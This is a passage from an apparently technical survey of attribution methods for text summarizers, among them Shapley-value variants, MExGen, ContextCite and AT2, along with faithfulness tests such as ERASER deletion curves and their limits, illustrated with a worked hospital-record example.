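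KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the problem as a regression. It scores a sample of masked records and finds the additive formula that fits them best, giving each coalition of s out of n lines the weight

weight = (n − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size s) × s × (n − s)]

For four lines, the weight is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three lines and 1/8 for coalitions of two. It is infinite for the empty and full records, so the formula must match both exactly. With these weights and all coalitions included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values, but the formula may still predict individual payoffs badly. For a record containing only line A, it predicts 2, although the actual payoff is 4. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of formula, but its developers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP reaches similar accuracy with fewer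 runs than separate sampling for each part.

The SHAP library's partition explainer is a hierarchical method for text that arranges the tokens in a tree. SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation* plots such a tree for a pair of sentences. The explainer divides the payoff between the two largest branches, then divides each branch's share between its own branches, and stops when it has used its allotted runs. This takes far less computation because it skips most coalitions, but the scores depend on the tree. Suppose a pharmacist's line E also reports the penicillin reaction. The Shapley values of A, B and E are then 4/3 each. If the tree puts A on one branch and B and E on the other, A gets 2, and B and E get 1 each.

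SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* applies the partition explainer to DistilBART, a small summarizer, as it summarizes an article about Welsh rugby. The summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies". The article raises the log-odds of the word "New" from −6.11 to −1.22. More than half of that rise comes from three neighbouring stretches of text, which report that Davies became chairman and succeeded David Pickering. This explanation is sensible, and the article can support "New" in this way without using the word.

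The notebook then repeats the calculation as if the model were a black box. The model summarizes each masked article, and a second model estimates the log-odds from the resulting text. A passage about three players joining a Paris club now scores highest for "New", at 0.332, compared with about 0.01 in the white-box version. The passage about Pickering scores 0.263. This is one word in one article, but it shows how much the choice of payoff can change which passage is highlighted. The tree also splits the figure "£3.3m" at the decimal point and scores the two halves separately, which would be awkward in a financial report.

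Gradient SHAP uses gradients instead of masking. It picks a random baseline from a set and a random point between that baseline and the real input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages over many draws. With only one baseline, it is in effect integrated gradients with random steps instead of evenly spaced ones. Sundararajan and Najmi relate integrated gradients to Shapley values by cutting each input feature into many small increments and treating each increment as a player. Adding the increments in random order moves almost straight from the baseline to the input, so the Shapley values of this larger game approach integrated gradients for a smooth model. Gradient SHAP in Inseq gives attributions of this kind, which can differ from those obtained by masking whole words.

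### MExGen

The MExGen toolkit first scores whole sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases of up to ten words, which it finds by analyzing each sentence's grammar. It then scores the resulting mixture of sentences and phrases. It splits at most three sentences with DistilBART and the top quarter with larger models, so it can score the most important parts of a long article in detail without scoring every phrase.

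Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three scoring algorithms, all with costs that grow in proportion to the number of units. Leave-one-out is the cheapest. C-LIME fits an additive formula to about five or ten masked versions per unit and removes no more than two or three units at a time. L-SHAP keeps the Shapley average but restricts it to a unit's neighbours. If N is the set of neighbours and K the largest number of them removed together, the score of unit i is

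scoreᵢ = 1/(K + 1) × Σ_R [1 / (number of sets in N of the same size as R)] × [payoff without R − payoff without R and i]

where R runs over all sets of up to K neighbours, including the empty set.

L-SHAP can score line B of the hospital record using one neighbour on each side and K = 2. Removing B alone causes no drop. If one neighbour is already gone, removing B causes a drop of 4 when the missing neighbour is A and none when it is C, for an average of 2. If both are gone, the drop is 4. The average of 0, 2 and 4 is 2, the exact Shapley value. But if ten unrelated lines separated the nurse's note from the physician's, L-SHAP would never remove both, and each would score zero. C-LIME could remove them together, but a record of 40 lines has 780 pairs, and a couple of hundred masked versions may not include one that removes both notes.

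The experiments covered summaries of news articles from two collections, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, as well as answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. For each method, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked text until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how much the target score fell along the way. The table shows the area under that curve for the summaries, where higher is better:

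| Collection and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSum, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |

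DistilBART has 306 million parameters and Flan-UL2 has 20 billion. The DistilBART rows use log-probabilities and 1,000 articles, while the others use a text-only score and 500 articles, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. MExGen beat the partition explainer in all but one row, although the partition explainer had at least as many runs.

Leave-one-out did almost as well as the more elaborate algorithms, which seems to contradict the example of the four-line record. News summaries may rarely depend on repeated facts. The experiment's design also makes the results look more alike, because with Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three versions of MExGen used leave-one-out to decide which sentences to split, so all three could miss the same repeated facts at that stage. None of the test collections resembles hospital records, which often state an allergy many times.

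MExGen also did better than prompting models to explain their own summaries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave a model its summary and the numbered units of the article, and asked it to rank the units that had mattered most. On XSum, rankings from the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 scored 9.5, against 19.0 for L-SHAP with log-probabilities. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer on CNN/Daily Mail, with 13.5 against 14.1 for C-LIME. Both models are well behind the current state of the art, so newer models may have closed the remaining gap.

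The 88 practitioners in the study of highlights thought C-LIME explained the summaries better than L-SHAP, even though the two were nearly equal in the deletion test. Of the practitioners, 56% preferred the mixture of sentences and phrases to whole sentences, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Shapley values for long sources

Other researchers have kept the Shapley value and looked for games that need less computation. *TracLLM* (2025) narrows down a long context in layers. It divides the texts into groups, estimates each group's contribution, keeps the K best groups, splits those and repeats until every group holds a single text. With K = 4, no layer after the first has more than eight groups, and eight groups have only 256 coalitions. Ten layers are enough for 1,024 passages, so even exact Shapley values would take at most 2,560 runs of the model.

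The method has a proof that the search keeps every important text, provided K is at least the number of important texts. The proof uses a payoff of 1 if the model gives exactly the original output and 0 otherwise. It covers two cases, one where any single important text is enough to produce the output and one where all of them are necessary. The hospital summary fits neither case, because it needs line C together with either A or B. The guarantee also does not carry over directly to most target scores for summaries, because scores such as log-probabilities can take many values, not just 0 and 1.

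*TokenShapley* (2025) instead replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour predictor, a type for which researchers could already compute exact Shapley values efficiently. The predictor stores each stretch of the context with the token that follows it, and predicts a new token from the most similar stored stretches. The scores are exact for this substitute, but how well they explain the language model depends on how closely the two agree. TextGenSHAP, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues discuss, keeps the original model and speeds up sampling with speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. It needs output probabilities, so it does not work with closed models that return only text.

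### Cheaper relatives

ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is closer to LIME than to SHAP. It repeatedly masks a random set of input sentences, half of them on average, and records how probable the original response is each time. It then fits an additive formula that gives each sentence a score, with a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. Because most statements depend on only a few sentences, a few dozen masked versions are often enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that ContextCite works at one fixed level of detail and requires the model's probabilities.

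When fitted to every masked version of the four-line record without a penalty, this regression gives the same scores as Shapley: 2, 2, 1 and 0. The scores differ when a fact is repeated more often. If five lines state the allergy, each one matters only when the other four are masked, which happens in 1 case out of 16. Each line then scores 4/16 = 0.25, compared with a Shapley value of 0.8, and the penalty might remove all five. A method that masks half the record at a time is therefore worse at finding heavily repeated facts, though it needs much less computation.

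AT2, short for "attribution with attention", is a 2025 method by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry that avoids masking when it explains a new text. It computes a score from the attention weights:

score of token j = Σₕ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to token j)

Here θₕ is a learned weight for each head. Training fits these weights to the measured effects of masking on many example texts, so heads whose attention predicts those effects get larger weights. After training, the attention weights from a single pass are enough to estimate the effects for a new text. This is a more careful use of attention than averaging over all heads because it is based on the effects of masking, but it requires white-box access and new training for every model. The learned weights also stay the same for every text, whereas Baan and colleagues found that a summarizer's heads could behave differently from one article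 to the next.

For models that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains two small networks. The first is an energy-based model, which gives a low number to a prompt and response that belong together and a high number to a mismatch. It learns from the closed model's real responses, mixed with responses to other prompts and text from other writers. The second network learns to pick prompt sentences that match a chosen response sentence well, so that the sentences left over match it badly. Once trained, the second network explains a new response without calling the closed model.

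Training takes 20,000 calls. The paper compares this with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 calls per prompt, so training reduces the total number of calls after 20 prompts. MExGen's rule of five to ten masked versions per unit would need only 75 to 150 calls for a prompt of about 15 sentences. Compared with that, training reduces the total only after roughly 130 to 270 prompts, which is still few for a busy hospital.

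The tests used answers to questions and short biographies written from lists of facts, not summaries of long documents. In one test, the model wrote one biography from only the selected facts and another from only the remaining facts, and a second model scored how well each supported the original sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the two scores was 0.108 with the new method, 0.131 with LIME and 0.060 with a method that matched similar words. When the test instead measured the probability of the original sentence, word matching scored 0.725 and the new method 0.124.

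Such a network may also fail to identify causes. It learns which sentences go together, which is close to learning whether the source supports a statement. If the summarizer guessed azithromycin from the penicillin reaction, the network would probably still choose line C, because line C matches the statement. The paper acknowledges that its attributions are observational rather than causal. Masking line C and running the summarizer again could reveal the guess.

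### What the model does with a masked record

All masking methods assume that the model's behaviour on masked sources reflects its behaviour on real ones. Kumar and colleagues doubt this because a model has learned little about inputs unlike its training data. Its output on them may be arbitrary, yet the explanation depends on that output. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved harmlessly on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

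This particularly affects Shapley values because they give each coalition size the same total weight. In a record of 40 lines, half the weight in a line's score goes to versions with fewer than 20 other lines present. A model asked to summarize an almost empty record might well reply that information is missing, and the probability of the original summary then reflects that tendency as much as the missing facts.

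This objection can be partly answered for text. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, and real records vary greatly in length, so a shortened record is less strange than a patient whose age and date of birth disagree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues delete units rather than insert a marker. They also tried filling the gaps with plausible words from a BERT model, without measurable benefit. MExGen removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the text close to the original but can miss repeated facts, since a fact stated in five places remains after any three of them are removed.

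Statisticians often prefer to fill the gaps with values that fit the remaining input, which *shapr* supports for tabular data. The filled-in records look realistic, but a good replacement may restore the information that masking removed. Given lines A and B, a plausible replacement for line C could easily mention azithromycin. The penicillin lines would then get credit for predicting line C, even if the summarizer had copied the drug name directly from C. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between unrealistic inputs and indirect credit a catch-22.

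Randomness is another problem when a payoff comes from newly generated text. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the Shapley guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. If the software runs each coalition once and stores the payoff, the scores still add up correctly, but the kidney-test line may get a nonzero score by chance. If it generates a new summary every time a coalition comes up, the scores may not add up correctly either. Scores based on teacher forcing largely avoid these problems because the summary is fixed.

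### Lines that depend on each other

Removing one line can change the meaning of another. Suppose a record has the heading "No evidence of:" with "pneumonia" on the next line, and the summary correctly states that the patient does not have pneumonia. Let the payoff be 0 with neither line or with the heading alone, and 2 with both. "Pneumonia" alone looks like a diagnosis and makes the summary's statement less likely, so let its payoff be −3.

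The heading adds 0 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for a Shapley value of 2.5. The word "pneumonia" adds −3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for a value of −0.5. The two values correctly sum to 2. The statement depends on both lines, but a clinician would see "pneumonia" in the colour for contrary evidence.

The simplest remedy is to treat the two lines as one unit, which then scores 2. MExGen also lets a user exclude chosen text from masking, and if the heading is always present, "pneumonia" scores 2. A more general solution, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is to average only over orders that make sense, such as those in which a heading comes before its items. The heading then gets 0 and "pneumonia" gets 2. This gives up symmetry, and the results depend on what the user already knows about the document. Kumar and colleagues see that as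 a serious limitation, but the layout of a medical record is usually easier to establish than the causes behind a set of statistics.

### Several Shapley values for one summary

A coalition's payoff depends on what replaces the absent parts. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common replacements: random values, values that fit the rest of the input, and values that follow a causal model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the choices give such different results that the uniqueness theorem no longer singles out one set of scores. In their example, a model that predicted the course of diabetes ignored seven of its ten inputs. Averaging over patients who shared the known values gave each of the seven a nonzero score, while replacing absent values with a fixed baseline gave each a score of zero.

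The first of those two options fails for documents. If no other record in the archive contains any of the four lines, and the archive's average payoff is zero, whichever line joins first identifies the record and earns the full payoff of 5. Each line comes first equally often, so all four get 1.25, including the kidney test.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a fixed baseline and prove that, once it is chosen, only one method satisfies their extended list of conditions. *Shapley in Context* (2026) supports this choice for financial text. It finds that baseline Shapley values preserve conditions drawn from financial reasoning, mainly about how a score should respond when a feature's effect grows, and calls the values a reliable tool. These results leave open whether an absent sentence should be deleted, blanked out or replaced by neutral text. Publishing the baseline with the scores lets others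 repeat the calculation, and trying a second baseline shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of baseline.

Shapley values also depend on how the input is divided into parts. Kumar and colleagues show that counting a duplicate as a separate player changes every player's share. If the nurse's note consisted of two sentences that each reported the reaction, it would get 2 × 4/3 = 2.67 in total and the physician's note 1.33, instead of 2 each, even though the model, the record and the summary would be the same.

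### Fair shares and other questions

Even with an agreed payoff, users may not learn what they want to know from a fair division. In the hospital game, either allergy line is enough to earn 4, and each has a Shapley value of 2. If both lines were needed, the Shapley values would be the same, but a mistake in one line would be enough to change the summary. Each line's leave-one-out score is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. Showing both kinds of score takes only one extra run per line.

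Kumar and colleagues give a related example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. When asked why a beetle has long wings, people tend to prefer the temperature as an explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If long wings count as a payoff of 1 and a beetle carries both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature gets the highest value, which matches people's preference, but the values don't show that it is necessary.

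*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some yes-or-no functions, an irrelevant input gets a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. The paper counts an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values determine the output. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in language models, and the paper leaves the frequency of such functions to future work. Still, a user who wants a minimal set of supporting lines has reason to search for that set directly.

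The leave-one-out scores of zero for the two allergy lines are therefore correct, but they are useful only for a narrow question. They show a clinician that the summary would still have mentioned the allergy without the nurse's note. A clinician who wants to find every entry behind the allergy statement should not use them, because both lines score zero and would be missed.

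## Tests of whether attributions show what the summarizer used

We know which lines matter in the four-line hospital record because its payoffs are invented. Nobody can look up which lines a real summarizer used, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They remove the text with the highest attribution scores, or remove everything else, and measure how the target score changes.

### Deleting the highlighted text or keeping nothing else

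*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, defined the two tests that became the most widely used. If r is the highlighted part of the source, then

comprehensiveness = score(source) − score(source without r)

sufficiency = score(source) − score(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness value means the model needed the highlighted text, and a low sufficiency value means this text was almost enough by itself. *ERASER* used the probability of the predicted class as the score. For a summary sentence, the score can be its log-probability under teacher forcing.

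With the payoffs from the Shapley example (4 for line A, line B or both, and 1 more for line C), the two tests favour different highlights:

| Highlighted lines | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 0 |

If the highlight can cover only two lines, lines A and B score best on comprehensiveness, while lines A and C score best on sufficiency. A study can therefore make either highlight look better by reporting only one of the two scores.

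Most attribution methods score every token rather than select a set, so the tester also has to choose a cutoff. *ERASER* deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averages the drops in the model's score. Plotting that score against the amount deleted gives a deletion curve. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with such curves, deleting whole sentences. CAGE did better than discarding the prefix scores in all 40 comparisons on two datasets.

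A drop is hard to interpret without a baseline. On film reviews, *ERASER* reports a comprehensiveness of 0.058 for deleting words in random order, 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. Attention was less faithful than LIME by this test but more plausible, since it agreed better with the passages that people had marked as reasons (0.417 against 0.280). For news summarizers, the article's opening sentences are a harder baseline than random ones because reporters put the main facts at the top. A method that can't beat this baseline may have found little more than that habit.

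*ERASER* presents its tests as a starting point and calls the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### How the tests can mislead

The tests share a weakness with the masking methods they evaluate. Masked text is unlike the model's training data, so the score may fall whichever words are missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) addresses this problem. Madsen and colleagues call attribution scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the comparison is valid. In their view, gradient methods fail to predict the effects, while masking methods make the comparison invalid because the masked input is too unlike the training data. This seems too sweeping for whole-sentence deletions, which leave readable text, but the definition is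 useful because it requires testers to state which changes count.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* adapts the two tests to closed models by having the model write again from the selected sentences alone and from the remaining ones. Even when the right sentences are removed, a generative model can produce plausible text from memory, which limits how well any method can do on comprehensiveness. If someone deletes line C and the summarizer still writes "azithromycin", either the highlight was wrong or the model guessed the drug from the penicillin reaction, and the test does not show which.

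Repeated facts cause another error. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one of the three adjectives leaves the rating positive. The two allergy entries behave the same way. Deleting several words at once helps only if the attribution ranked all the copies near the top.

Zhou and Shah also prove that leave-one-out must rank first on some tests, because its scores are the effects that those tests measure. One such test checks whether deleting the top-scored word changes the predicted class. Another correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word alone. The correlations between attention flow and masking in Abnar and Zuidema's study therefore show how closely attention flow matches leave-one-out, which misses repeated facts.

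Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no such ready-made winner, but a computer can search for one. Zhou and Shah tried each word of a sentence as the most important, kept the 100 best partial rankings, extended each by one more word, and continued until they had ranked every word. The table shows results for a classifier of short film comments:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
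|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah ask why, if these tests measure the quality of an explanation, anyone should use a method other than searching directly for the ranking that scores best. The search's rankings also did well on other measures and on tasks with known answers, so they found little sign of the expected problem, that it would produce rankings that exploit the test and are otherwise worthless. But comparing methods by their test scores may partly measure how closely each method resembles the test. LIME and SHAP, the best of the established methods here, both work by removing words, as the tests do.

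*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes attribution methods for giving importance to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome being predicted. Suppose a blood test measures a substance plus some background noise, and a separate reading measures the noise alone. A good model subtracts the noise reading from the blood test. Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give the noise reading importance, as does the image version of the deletion test, even though the reading is unrelated to the illness. These scores correctly show that the model used the reading, but they would mislead a doctor who took a high score as evidence about the patient.

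### Controlling how much text remains

Deleting words outright is crude, so Zhao and Shan proposed gentler tests in 2024. One test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and replaces the vectors of the other words with zeros. It then measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change, relative to the change when every vector is zero. The comprehensiveness test instead removes each word with a probability equal to its score.

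Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests compare methods on unequal terms. A method whose scores are generally high keeps more of the text, and a model given more text behaves more as it did with the full text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients kept 18, and value zeroing, which blanks a token's representation inside the network, kept 8. Random scores also beat integrated gradients on the sufficiency test, with 0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better in this version.

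The remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average comes out at a fixed share π:

average of (scoreᵢ)^α = π

If a method gives the four lines of the hospital record scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, it would keep 35% of the lines on average. Setting α = 0.5 changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which raises that average to 55% without changing the order of the lines. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

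They tested Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, none of which involves summarizing. Two are at least writing tasks, in which the model explains events in short stories or writes biographies. The figures below average those two, and higher is better throughout:

| Method | Keeping, Llama | Keeping, Mistral | Removing, Llama | Removing, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
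| Attention, last layer | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Value zeroing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Integrated gradients was among the best methods when the software kept the high-scoring words, but on Mistral it did worse than random scores when the software removed those words. It ran with 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so more steps might have improved its results.

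Grad-ELLM had the best average score on the removal test across all five datasets for both models. On Llama, that lead depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 (the measure can exceed 1). On the other four, Grad-ELLM and DeepLIFT both averaged 0.55, slightly below attention and value zeroing at 0.57.

More worryingly, the methods generally beat random scores only when π was above about one half. Highlighting a few lines of a long record corresponds to a much smaller π. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their correction also doesn't solve the older problem, because a text with some of its vectors set to zero is still unlike any real text.

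### What happened when researchers tested summarizers

*Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (Tuckey, Broda and Russo, 2019) examined a recurrent network with 21 million parameters that summarized the first 400 words of news articles. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score for a chosen output word back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. This gave one saliency map of the article for each of the first 50 summary words.

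The 50 maps for an article were almost identical. In a story about a plane crash, the map for "the" and the map for "investigation", more than 20 words later, highlighted nearly the same text. Neither highlighted "video", although the summary was largely about a video. The attention weights changed drastically from word to word and were unrelated to the maps. When Tuckey and colleagues blocked the relevance that flowed back through the attention mechanism, the maps hardly changed.

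The identical maps may have been accurate rather than a failure of the method. Tuckey and colleagues suspect that this network passed most of its information from encoder to decoder all at once and used attention only for small adjustments. The summaries were poor and often repeated themselves, which is consistent with a network that made little use of particular passages.

To check, they averaged the absolute scores over the 50 maps and deleted either the 7% of words with the highest averages or the 7% with the lowest. For the plane crash article, deleting the high-scoring words reduced the summary to a repeated "unknown" marker, while deleting the low-scoring ones left it readable. For another article, there was no clear difference between the two deletions. The maps for the two articles looked equally convincing, so a reader could not have known which to distrust without the deletion test.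 The study reports examples rather than totals, and it averaged the maps, so it did not test the explanation of any single word.

Xu and Durrett worked with BART, a much better summarizer, and began by setting aside the summary words that need no explanation from the source. For each summary word, they compared the summarizer's predictions when it could see the article with two sets of predictions made without the article, one from BART before it was trained to summarize and one from the finished summarizer. They measured the distance between two sets of predictions as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, which ranges from 0 to 2.

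On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, both models could predict 17.6% of the words without the article. These were mostly function words and familiar names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For 69.6% of the words, neither model came close to the full one, so these words depended on the article. Only the finished summarizer could predict another 2.1% without the article. Some of these came from the stock phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens 0.5% of the training summaries.

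The general model alone could predict a further 2.5%, and this was more common on the other collection, CNN/Daily Mail. Xu and Durrett suspected memorization, so they searched a public web collection of the kind that developers train such models on and found 4.46% of the CNN/Daily Mail test examples in it. For a memorized phrase, an attribution would highlight parts of the article that the model did not need.

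They then tested attribution methods on the XSum words that did depend on the article. In one pair of tests, the model saw only the top-scored tokens or sentences. In the other, it saw the article with those tokens masked or those sentences removed. Xu and Durrett measured how well it still predicted the original word, and included random and opening text for comparison. The summary about the London mayoral election shows why they needed both kinds of test:

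| Predicted word | Top-scored source word | Probability when the model sees only that word | Probability when that word is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameron" | "minister" | rises from 0.01 to 0.90 | stays at 0.99 |
| "Sadiq" | "Khan" | stays at 0.01 | falls from 0.97 to 0.38 |

"Minister" was nearly enough for the model to write "Cameron", but other words in the article had the same effect. "Khan" was important for writing "Sadiq" but did not help by itself.

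Integrated gradients narrowly did best in the tests, and leave-one-out fell behind as more tokens were removed, even though the tests worked by removing tokens. A removal test therefore doesn't always favour a removal method, at least when it removes more than one piece at a time. The results were similar whether BART saw whole sentences or isolated words, which suggests that unfamiliar input did not decide the outcome. The same may not be true of a current chat model, which may respond to a fragment by asking for the rest.

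The study also suggests that a sentence is often a sensible unit for a highlight. For half of the article-dependent words on XSum, a single sentence gave the model's word a probability of at least 0.96. Other words needed a combination of sentences. In 16.7% of the cases Xu and Durrett searched on CNN/Daily Mail, and 6.0% on XSum, a pair of sentences raised the probability by at least 0.5 over any single sentence.

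One of these combinations produced an error. The article reported that the rider Charlotte Dujardin had won Olympic gold and that the Rio Games would be her horse's last. BART merged the two sentences and wrote that Dujardin was retiring. Highlighting both sentences would correctly show where the false statement came from, but a reader might take them as confirmation that it was true.

### When methods disagree

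Many users never run a deletion test and instead check whether two methods highlight the same text. Aswani and Shetty measured how often that happens, using attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP on 500 articles each from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. The main measure was the overlap between the k highest-scoring sentences of two methods:

feature agreement = (number of sentences in both top-k lists) / k

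On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, with an overlap of 0.75 at k = 11, and attention and LIME agreed least. On CNN/Daily Mail, attention and DeepLIFT also had the highest overlap at k = 11, at 0.60. Agreement on exact order was much lower. Even for attention and DeepLIFT on XSum, only about a fifth of the top two sentences matched in both identity and position.

Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random lists of k sentences from an article of n sentences overlap by k/n on average. XSum articles average 431 words, perhaps 20 sentences, so random scores would give an overlap of about 11/20 = 0.55 at k = 11. An overlap of 0.75 is only about 0.20 above that. Rank correlation is easier to interpret because it is zero for unrelated rankings. On XSum, it was 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT but only 0.10 between attention and LIME.

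Aswani and Shetty tried to reduce the disagreement by dividing each article into groups of sentences on similar subjects. They applied the four methods to each group and averaged the agreement. With k = 4, the overlap between attention and DeepLIFT on XSum rose above 0.85. On CNN/Daily Mail, the overlap between attention and Gradient SHAP rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

Much of this gain could arise because random lists overlap more when there are fewer sentences to choose from. Two random top-four lists overlap by 4/6 = 0.67 on average in a group of six sentences, but by only 4/35 = 0.11 in an article of 35. The rank correlations, which don't rise automatically in shorter texts, did not improve. The correlation between attention and DeepLIFT on XSum fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

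The segmented version also has the model summarize each group separately, so the scores explain several small summaries instead of the one the reader has. If the two allergy entries were in one group and the discharge lines in another, no run of the model would produce the sentence "Allergic to penicillin; went home on azithromycin", and the scores could not show that the penicillin reaction had led the model to guess azithromycin.

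Even real agreement between methods would not establish faithfulness, which the study did not measure. Aswani and Shetty cite Neely and colleagues, who warn that agreement alone may not validate an explanation method. Two methods can agree because they share a bias, for instance towards the opening of a text. They can also disagree while both are correct because they answer different questions, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do about the two allergy entries. Disagreement is still a useful warning to users who assume that every highlight means the same thing.

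### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

These experiments leave open whether a better method could pass every test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the large family of methods that are both complete and linear cannot, at least for questions about how a model would respond to a changed input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

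Two models with a single input x can get the same score even though they respond differently to a change in x. Let the baseline be 0 and the real value 2. The first model outputs x/2, while the second climbs to 1.5 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real value, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But a slight increase in x from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

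The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the real input, there is a model that has both. Suppose a user wants to judge from the scores whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. In the worst case, the probability of recognizing a rising model and the probability of recognizing a falling one add up to at most 1:

P(correct if rising) + P(correct if falling) ≤ 1

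Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

The proof assumes that inputs can vary around their real values and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. The result concerns what the scores can guarantee. It doesn't show that they are useless for every trained model, since training might rarely produce models for which they fail.

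Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, none of which contained text. They then tried to predict from the attribution scores how the output would respond to changes in single inputs. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

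The theorem rules out some common readings of attribution scores. A positive score does not, in general, mean that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain rules had no effect on patients' survival. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that confusing attribution with causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. It explains that most methods measure an association relative to a chosen reference, and that their results can be read as causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

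How well the theorem applies to summarization depends on the question. If a clinician asks what would happen if line C were deleted, the line has only two states, and the deleted state is the baseline. The theorem does not directly apply because its assumptions do not hold. If the clinician instead asks whether the summary would change if line C named another drug, a token can take tens of thousands of values, and a baseline made of mask tokens does not name any of the drugs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof extends to inputs with more than a few separate values, so this question is much closer to the cases it covers. Even for deletion, Shapley values can fail to determine the answer, as they did for the two allergy entries.

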